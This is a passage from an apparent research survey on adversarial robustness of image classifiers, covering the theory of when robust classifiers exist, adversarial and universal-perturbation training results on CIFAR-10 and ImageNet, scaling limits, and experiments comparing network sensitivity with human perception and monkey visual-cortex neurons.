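
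### When a robust classifier must exist

If any two images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest image is robust, because no change smaller than $r$ to any of these images can alter its label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes of standard image data sets are separated in this way. They concluded that a classifier whose output changes slowly near the data could be both accurate and robust.

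A finite sample is weak evidence for this, though, because random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart. Gilmer and colleagues found that the closest two of 10,000 random points on the 500-dimensional sphere were 1.25 apart. If the two halves of that sphere were two classes, they would look well separated in such a sample, even though half of all points on the sphere lie within 0.03 of the boundary. Separation protects future images only if it holds for the whole classes, and that can't be established from a data set.

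Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, state the condition for whole distributions. They call data "concentrated" when most of its probability lies in a region of tiny volume, which is almost the opposite of what concentration of measure requires. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense. To withstand L2 changes of size $\epsilon$, most of that class must fit into a fraction of about

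$$e^{-n\epsilon}$$

of the volume that the classifier assigns to it, with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1. For 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.036$, roughly the usual CIFAR-10 budget at that scale, the fraction is about $10^{-48}$. This sounds extreme, but shrinking a region by 3.5% in every dimension has the same effect.

Two classes could occupy the same small region, so small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its images lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's region. Then a classifier exists that fails on at most a share $\delta+\gamma$ of images under attack.

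In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a point on the sphere and becomes denser towards that point, while the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the classes. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.01 can change the label of only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, however many dimensions the sphere has. The bound from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* places no limit on robustness here because $U$ is infinite.

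Photographs plausibly meet the condition on volume, since Salvatore and colleagues measured only about 20 effective dimensions in a class of real pictures. But even if a robust classifier exists, ordinary training may not find it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out that when data are low-dimensional, many directions lead away from them, and a network can label the data correctly while mislabelling points right beside them. They prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples cover the data densely enough. They also prove a trade-off between norms, so the decision boundary that is most robust to perturbations measured in one norm may be a poor one for another.

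*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection to the concentration theorems. Photographs of cats may make up a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that a network labels "cat". If the photographs were deep inside that region, most of the region could lie near its boundary without any photograph being vulnerable. The theorems therefore don't explain why photographs lie so close to the boundaries of ordinary networks.

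### The trade-off with accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Their example combines one input value that predicts the label fairly reliably with many that barely predict it individually but predict it very accurately together. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and the first value matches it 90% of the time. Each of the other 3,071 values averages 0.05 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1.

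The average of the weak values has the correct sign 99.7% of the time. An attacker who may change each value by 0.1 can shift them all toward the wrong sign, and their average is then right only 0.3% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

No cleverer classifier avoids the choice. After the attack, the weak values of a positive example look exactly like those of a negative one, so a classifier that relies on them enough to be very accurate will be fooled. If $p$ is the reliability of the first value and $\delta$ is the clean error, robust accuracy is at most

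$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For the classifier with 99.7% accuracy, that is about 2.5%. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) stresses that neither unlimited data nor an optimal classifier removes the trade-off. Robustness is still possible in this example, but it lowers accuracy by 9.7 points. The example also has a universal direction, because the attacker adds or subtracts the same vector for every input.

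The dispute is over whether photographs resemble this example. In the example, the attack changes which answer the evidence supports, so a perfectly rational observer would change their answer too. This differs from an image whose perturbation nobody notices. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the trade-off depends on judging the altered input by its original label, whereas their own theorem uses the label that is correct after the change.

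Yang and colleagues argue that no trade-off is inherent, because the classes in real data sets are separated. They attribute the accuracy lost in practice to training methods that either fail to make the output change slowly as the input changes or generalise poorly. Separation in a sample cannot settle this either. If 10,000 examples of each class were drawn from the task above, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by nearly 4 in some value, compared with an attack size of 0.1. Human vision is a stronger objection to an inherent trade-off, because people seem to be accurate and robust on the same photographs.

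### The price in data

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples than learning one that is accurate only without an attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two Gaussian clouds with opposite centres. Suppose the data have 3,072 dimensions, the centres are $+1$ and $-1$ in every coordinate, and the standard deviation is 4.5. A linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights is right about 99.6% of the time. If an attacker may change each value by 0.5, it is right about 1% of the time. A classifier whose weights are the average of twenty labelled examples is right more than 99.9% of the time under the same attack.

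Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number any learning method needs for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. They also trained networks on image sets of increasing size and found that reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more examples than reaching it on clean images.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into one part that measures whether the classifier is right and another that measures whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Estimating the second part requires no labels. They show that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning. In their experiments, extra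 unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for Gaussian and binary data that additional training examples can at first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which one input value always has the same sign as the label. A simple learner finds this value and classifies every clean input correctly, and every task also has a perfectly robust classifier, but together these facts do not imply that a learner can find the robust classifier. The robustness of human vision therefore does not prove that robustness can be learned from a training set, since people may have information that the training set lacks.

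### The price in computation and size

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue that the obstacle to robustness is computational. They prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples contain enough information to find it. However, the search may take exponential time. Their theorem is compatible with the result on Gaussian clouds, since "relatively few" can still be many more examples than ordinary learning needs.

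They then constructed a task that a linear classifier learns easily and for which a robust classifier exists. They proved that no efficient algorithm that learns from approximate averages over the data, instead of from individual examples, can find a robust classifier for this task. Many standard methods fall into this category. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

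Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a price on robustness in the number of weights. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its steepest slope is then at least around

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting the examples takes around $n$ weights, but fitting them with a gentle slope takes around $nd$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is the difference between 50,000 weights and about 154 million. If only 20 effective dimensions count, the requirement falls to about a million.

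The law gives only a necessary condition for robustness, so a network can have enough weights and still be fragile. It also concerns the network's steepest slope across all inputs, which may not be near any photograph. Finally, it assumes that the data have a form of concentration of measure, which real images may lack.

Size does not seem to limit the robustness of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, for which the formula gives a slope of about 4. In the measurements by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, a quarter of images changed label under perturbations of at most 0.02% of their length, which implies slopes in the thousands if the output has to change by about 1. Unless the factors missing from the formula are very large, a network of the same size could fit the same images with a much smaller slope than ordinary training produces.

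## What training for robustness has achieved

If a network of ordinary size could fit its training images while its output changed much more gradually with the input, a better training method might produce such a network. Attempts at robust training therefore also test whether the vulnerability can be removed. On small images, researchers have nearly eliminated vulnerability to universal perturbations of the usual size, with little loss of accuracy. Input-specific attacks are much harder to stop, and the best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under these attacks.

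### Fine-tuning on a fixed pool

In their 2017 study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make the network VGG-F more robust by training it on images altered by universal perturbations. They computed ten perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through its data. Each training image had a 50% chance of carrying one of the ten, scaled just enough to change its label. A new universal perturbation, computed for the fine-tuned network, changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

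Ten perturbations are a small sample of those that work. In the earlier calculation for CaffeNet, a random vector from a subspace of 100 dimensions had a typical component of 200 along each boundary normal, where 50 was enough. If fine-tuning makes the network ignore ten of the dimensions but leaves the boundaries equally close in the other 90, the typical component becomes

$$\frac{2{,}000}{\sqrt{90}}\approx 211,$$

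so the attacker has lost nothing.

On this picture, ten rounds would use up all 100 dimensions, and the fooling rate would eventually fall. It didn't, so the network probably became sensitive again to old perturbations, or to new ones, while it learned to ignore the latest pool. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that networks overfit to perturbations that stay fixed while the weights change. They also tested a method that keeps adding perturbations to the pool during training. It too did worse than ordinary adversarial training, so forgetting the old perturbations cannot be the whole problem.

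### Recomputing the perturbation during training

Mummadi and colleagues start from a simple relation between three kinds of loss. For a set $S$ of allowed perturbations that includes no change at all,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,L(x)\;\leq\;\max_{v\in S}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,L(x+v)\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_{\delta\in S}\,L(x+\delta).$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, the second is the loss under the worst universal perturbation, and the third is the loss that adversarial training minimises. The third term is at least as large as the second because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all of them. Adversarial training therefore also limits the damage from universal perturbations, but it guards against much more than that requires.

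Their method, shared adversarial training, has an objective that lies between the second and third terms. It splits each batch of training images into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the groups grow, the objective approaches the universal one. A perturbation shared by 64 images doesn't have to work on any others, so it takes no longer to compute than 64 separate ones. The researchers had to cap the loss on each image, because otherwise the attack could raise the average loss by making the model extremely wrong on a few images and no worse on the rest.

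Robustness to universal perturbations can be measured as the smallest L-infinity size at which a search finds one that makes a network misclassify 75% of images. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, this size was 14.9 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.25% clean accuracy. Shared adversarial training raised it to 22.7 without any loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 for a network with 90% accuracy. On 200 classes of ImageNet, the size rose from 8.4 to 15.0 without any loss of accuracy, and to 25.6, which is plainly visible, when clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

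Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, train networks directly against universal perturbations. They keep a single perturbation throughout training and improve it by one gradient step each time they update the weights. This takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, while adversarial training with seven attack steps takes about four times as much as their method. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network classified 93.5% of clean images correctly and 91.8% under a universal attack. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 9.2%.

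A single perturbation doesn't affect all classes equally. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noticed that one universal perturbation for CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on every class except birds, presumably because it made the network classify other images as birds. They therefore trained with a separate perturbation for each class. An attacker could not use these, since choosing the right one requires knowing the true label, but they expose the network to more variety. The table gives their results for a wide convolutional network at 8/255.

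| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, universal attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Adversarial, input-specific | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| One universal perturbation | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| One perturbation per class | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

With one perturbation per class, a universal attack lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Such results still give only an upper bound on robustness. Shafahi and colleagues tried a second attack on their own network, the 2017 algorithm, which was less effective than their gradient method. Testing such networks with waves and computer-graphics noise, which don't depend on gradients, would be a useful further check.

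### Why universal robustness costs less

Training against universal perturbations lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 1.3 points, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it by 9.4. The loss is larger for harder tasks. When Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet on the full ImageNet against universal perturbations of up to 10/255, its accuracy under a universal attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. They knew of no ImageNet model that could resist input-specific attacks of that size at all.

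A single network can also be much more robust to universal perturbations than to input-specific ones. The CIFAR-10 network that was 91.8% accurate under a universal attack was only 17.2% accurate under an input-specific one, much as in the example of the ring inside the circle. Adversarially trained networks show a similar gap. Input-specific attacks roughly halved the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, but when Shafahi and colleagues used universal perturbations to attack a network trained by the same method, its accuracy fell only about one point from its clean accuracy of 87.25%.

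So a classifier can learn CIFAR-10 without whatever makes the boundaries near different images similar. Jetley and colleagues had argued that suppressing the sensitive directions a network shares across images must make it less accurate. The 1.3-point loss in accuracy suggests that a network can learn to use most of the same information while being harder to disrupt. Their argument is still somewhat persuasive for ImageNet.

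Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an input-specific perturbation can erase features of the image, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add patterns of the wrong class. A universal perturbation can't erase features because it has to work on images whose features lie in different places. A network that learns to ignore faint added patterns is therefore protected against universal perturbations but not against erasure.

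Their experiment on street scenes fits this account. The network had to label every pixel, and the attacker tried to make it report a completely different street. Against the undefended network, a universal perturbation of size 19.9 was enough. After ordinary adversarial training, the attack needed a universal perturbation of size 62.5 or an input-specific one of size 11. Shared adversarial training raised the universal figure to 111.7, almost half the range from black to white, but lowered the input-specific figure to 5.9. The explanation is based on inspecting perturbations for one scene, so a test that measured erasing and adding separately would strengthen it.

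### The record for input-specific attacks

Croce and colleagues rank robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. The table lists some of the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 45.8%, though under a weaker attack.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A loss that balances accuracy and robustness | 84.92% | 53.08% |
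| 2019 | Additional unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Synthetic images from better generators | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More synthetic images and a better match of network size to data | 93.68% | 73.71% |

As of May 2026, the 2024 network still ranked first in the table. Some recent work improves smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under a combination of attacks by about 5 points, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean images.

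Much of the gain in robust accuracy came from extra data. In 2020, one group trained the same large architecture with and without extra images, and it reached 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. Larger networks also did better. A year later, with 100 million synthetic images, a small network reached 58.50%, a medium one 63.38% and a large one 66.10%.

On ImageNet, where the budget is only 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 29.22% for a ResNet-50 in 2019 to 59.68% for a large vision transformer, the leader as of May 2026. That transformer classifies 78.62% of clean images correctly, slightly more than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.52%, but it is a much stronger architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

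### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the CIFAR-10 record holder, asked how far more computing power could take this approach. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they adversarially trained convolutional networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They varied the quality of the images as well, and fitted a formula to the loss. For images of perfect quality it reduces to

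$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The constant $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become, and it is higher when the images are worse.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The study's best network reached 73.71% and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train.

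The constant $E$ corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need around $10^{30}$ operations to match them. That is up to a billion times the computation used to set the record, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating over almost nine orders of magnitude. A second formula that fits the same experiments gives $E=0.52$ instead of $0.48$. The conclusion that brute force is impractical is more reliable, because the target would still be far out of reach even if the figure were a thousand times too high.

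The ceiling also describes only one family of convolutional networks trained in one way, and a different method could have a different ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute it largely to the benchmark, because at 8/255 an attack on a very robust network sometimes changes an image so much that the original label no longer fits. Leaving out the images they judged invalid raises the record from 73.71% to 79.49%. No classifier should be expected to give those images their original labels, so part of the missing accuracy comes from the choice of perturbation budget.

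### Defences that failed and robustness that doesn't carry over

Many published defences looked strong until someone attacked them properly, often because they had only obscured the gradient that attacks use, without making the network more robust. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude from their benchmark, RobustBench, defences that have generally zero gradients, add randomness, or run an optimisation for each input.

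Some defences against universal perturbations put a second network in front of the classifier to detect and remove the perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues object that this assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the second network. Adversarial training has held up much better, although stronger attacks lower its measured accuracy too. In a small demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues measured a robust network's accuracy as 58% under a simple attack and 52% under two stronger ones.

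Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to another. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog lowers contrast across the whole image, a far larger change than the budget allows. Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when scores are averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. One network trained against L-infinity attacks averaged 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet, however, a robust network scored 36.09% on such corruptions, lower than the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

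Measured robustness also depends on the norm used to limit the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three norms and found worst-case failures that the L-infinity score alone does not reveal. A top-ranked network has therefore learned to resist a particular set of small changes, but it may have learned much less about which changes matter to people.

### What the record implies about an inherent limit

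Robust accuracy and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen since 2019, robust accuracy by more than 20 points. Any inherent limit on robust accuracy must be higher than the levels already reached, unless AutoAttack, the attack used to measure it, misses many adversarial examples. That both rose is also evidence against a strict trade-off between them, like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task.

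The generators of synthetic images typically learn from CIFAR-10's own training images, so their output contains little information that the original 50,000 images lacked. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 71.7%, far above the 57.14% that a large network had reached in 2020 without extra data. The original images evidently contained much of the information needed for robustness, but earlier training methods failed to extract it. This favours the explanations based on computation and training methods over the one based on too little data.

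It doesn't settle which of the two is right. The large amount of computation needed for each further point fits the view that robust learning is computationally hard, but the scaling law is a power law, and the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues concerns problems where the computation needed grows exponentially. A better method could also change the law, as better synthetic images already have. Salvatore and colleagues consider the dimension of a network's class regions a major obstacle to robustness, so penalizing that dimension is one candidate. If that beat the current record with the same amount of computation, the training method would be the more likely obstacle.

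## Comparisons with human and primate vision

People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, so researchers often cite human vision as proof that a robust classifier can exist. This robustness is hard to test, because an adversarial example is by definition an image that a person would still classify correctly. An experiment on people needs another standard for the right answer, such as the judgement of someone with plenty of time or the label of the original photograph.

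### Perturbations computed on ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used the first standard in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each perturbation on ten convolutional networks at once, some with a layer added to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The limit on perturbation size was 32/255, which people can notice but which rarely changes what they see when they have time to look. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

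The perturbations did more than degrade the image. People made more mistakes when the perturbation aimed at the wrong class than when the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped version has the same magnitude but changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Each participant classified images from up to three pairs of classes, and accuracy was lower with the original perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair. The researchers also showed pictures that belonged to neither class in the pair, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", and people chose the targeted class more than half the time.

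Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, appear to report the same experiment, and put the increase in errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbation budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one new experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and said which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question, so they weren't simply picking the less distorted version.

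When perturbations were limited to 2/255, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If a viewer follows the perturbation on a share $q$ of trials and guesses on the rest, the rate is $(1+q)/2$, so $q$ is 4% for people and 71% for the network. The human bias grew as the limit was raised, but people asked to classify a single picture made few errors even at 16/255.

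Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared bias to statistical patterns in natural images, because perturbations from both convolutional networks and transformers influenced people. This fits the non-robust features account, since a flaw specific to one network would be unlikely to make a picture look more like a cat to a person. People seem to respond to some of the same patterns as networks do, but give them far less weight.

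Agreement between people and networks is less clear for other adversarial images, such as abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can anticipate the labels networks give such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement is weak and falls to near chance once the experiment controls for superficial clues and the answers participants can choose from.

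### Perturbations computed on robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people much more than those made with ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect up to an L2 size of 30. At that size, perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the researchers designed perturbations to make people see a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

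The experiments measure their perturbation budgets differently, so the table converts them to the L2 norm for a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1. For L-infinity budgets, it gives the largest L2 norm they allow.

| Change | L2 size |
|---|---|
| Typical step to the decision boundary of CaffeNet | 0.2 |
| Smallest budget of Veerabadran and colleagues (2/255) | 3.0 |
| Universal perturbation of 2017 | 7.8 |
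| Largest budget of Veerabadran and colleagues (16/255) | 24 |
| Budget at which Gaziv and colleagues changed 90% of answers | 30 |
| Main budget of Elsayed and colleagues (32/255) | 49 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |

A perturbation of size 30 is large for research on networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, note that above about 20 an attacker can fool people simply by pasting in an object. Replacing a share $p$ of a photograph with part of another changes it by roughly $130\sqrt{p}$, so a change of size 30 is enough to replace about 5% of the picture, a square of 52 pixels on each side. Blending in a whole photograph of the target animal within the same limit had no effect on people, so the changes found using the robust network were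 unusually effective for their size. But if people still see a dog when they have longer to look, the picture arguably now shows a dog, and their answer is wrong only according to the original photograph's label.

The same problem arises on CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record-holding network. The team counted an image as invalid unless one person confidently chose its original label or at least two of the four classifiers chose that label. On 39% of the 727 invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label.

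The estimate that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set assumes that they would classify the other 7,371 images perfectly. The three viewers also made mistakes on the clean versions, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, which accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 points they lost. These figures are rough because there were only three viewers, all from the research team.

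### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity inside the brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each site picks up the activity of several neighbouring neurons. The researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the recorded responses, used its gradients to compute perturbations for each site, showed the altered pictures to the monkey, and refitted the model with the new responses. They repeated this over six days. If $r(x)$ is a site's response to image $x$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs, its sensitivity at a budget of $\epsilon$ is

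$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\leq\epsilon}|r(x+\delta)-r(x)|\right].$$

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the corresponding layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. On average, an L2 change of about 4 was enough to make a site respond to its least preferred kind of picture as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred kind. Even changes of size 1 affected the sites, although people asked to detect these changes were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

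Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why perception seems more stable than the neurons behind it. People may be less robust than they appear, or the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons. A later experiment by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), reported in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, makes the second explanation plausible. They studied groups of about ten neural sites in three monkeys. Their perturbations shifted activity in a chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times the measure of unwanted change in other directions. If an attack can shift activity at one site while barely affecting its neighbours, a decision that pools many sites may hardly change. The researchers did not test what the monkeys perceived.

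### Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain

An attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly and follow it for thousands of steps, but no one can do this with a person. Estimating a single gradient by changing one colour value at a time would require a person to judge 150,528 versions of a picture, which would take 84 hours at two seconds each, and most of the changes would be invisible. Experiments on people therefore use perturbations designed to fool networks. When these fail to fool people, that mismatch may be the reason.

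A system that resists perturbations computed on another system may still be vulnerable to perturbations computed on itself. Benz and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed on convolutional networks barely affected vision transformers, but those computed on the transformers fooled them on most images. Testing only the perturbations from convolutional networks would have made the transformers seem almost immune.

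The monkey experiments support the same conclusion. The measured effect of size-1 perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the model of the neurons improved, and nobody knows when it would stop growing. A model that predicts neurons well can also still be poor for designing attacks. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment* compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 that predicted monkey neurons' responses to photographs about equally well. Images designed with the robust network controlled the neurons far more precisely.

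Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show how much a direct attack matters when comparing networks with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of four networks matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices on the pictures designed to set it against another network. Every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so the average had to be about 50%, but none of the four did clearly better than the others.

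On pictures designed for other networks, the same four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. A network therefore agreed with people much less often on pictures designed for it. Nobody can design pictures for a person in this way, so a fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because the pictures are not small changes to photographs, the result concerns how networks classify images in general, not their robustness within a perturbation budget.

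The absence of a known strong attack on people is thus weak evidence that none exists, and the size of the measured effects is better evidence. At a perturbation size of 2/255, a network followed the perturbation on an estimated 71% of trials and people on 4%. The perturbations were computed from the gradients of other models, but the network was more similar to those models than people are, which probably exaggerates the gap. Better attacks would have to increase the measured sensitivity of the monkey's neurons about tenfold to match that of ordinary network units.

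The gap between people and robust networks is much smaller. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second adversarially trained ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the difference between people's estimated 90% accuracy and the network's 73.71% probably overstates how much more robust people are, because the estimate for people comes from images designed to fool a network, while the network's score comes from attacks on itself.

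### Universal perturbations and people

No published experiment appears to have tested universal perturbations on people. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* states that its patterns do not affect human classification, but its evidence is two example pictures in which a crane and some cups are still easy to recognise.

In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues compared a perturbation with its mirror image, each added to the same photograph. If people responded only to the pattern itself, the two versions should have worked equally well, because a mirrored cat pattern is still a cat pattern. People favoured the unmirrored version, so at least part of the effect depends on how the perturbation lines up with the photograph. A universal perturbation cannot line up with every photograph, so it may affect people even less.

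The only evidence about universal perturbations in monkeys is a prediction from a 2025 model by Gaziv and colleagues, who did not test it on the animals. The model predicted that adding one fixed perturbation to any picture would have no net effect in pushing neural activity in a chosen direction. But the model was built on an adversarially trained network, and such networks resist universal perturbations well, so the prediction may reflect the network more than the brain.

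A direct test on people would be easier with universal perturbations than with input-specific ones, because every trial tests the same pattern, whatever the photograph. Tsuzuku and Sato found waves that fool networks by varying only the frequency and observing the labels. The same search could use people's answers and would need no model of the brain. This would avoid much of the problem that researchers have more access to a network than to a brain.

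### What the comparison implies about an inherent limit

Human vision counts against the claim that every classifier of photographs must be as fragile as an ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks are stronger evidence against it, because researchers have attacked them directly. The human experiments cannot show that near-perfect robustness is possible, since nobody has measured how people respond to the worst perturbation within a given size limit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional, but this conclusion depends on people having near-perfect robustness.

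The experiments support one kind of limit on classifiers. When the allowed perturbation is large enough to change what people see, as it is for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, no classifier can both keep the original label and agree with people. This limit doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail on perturbations that leave people's answers almost unchanged.

People also have advantages that most image classifiers lack. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people see a moving, three-dimensional world, use vision for many purposes, and have brains with many feedback connections. To test whether the brain's representations help, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) trained networks to classify images while matching recorded activity in the human visual cortex. Robustness rose as the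 activity came from later stages of the visual pathway, which suggests that the brain has learned something useful that networks don't get from labels alone.
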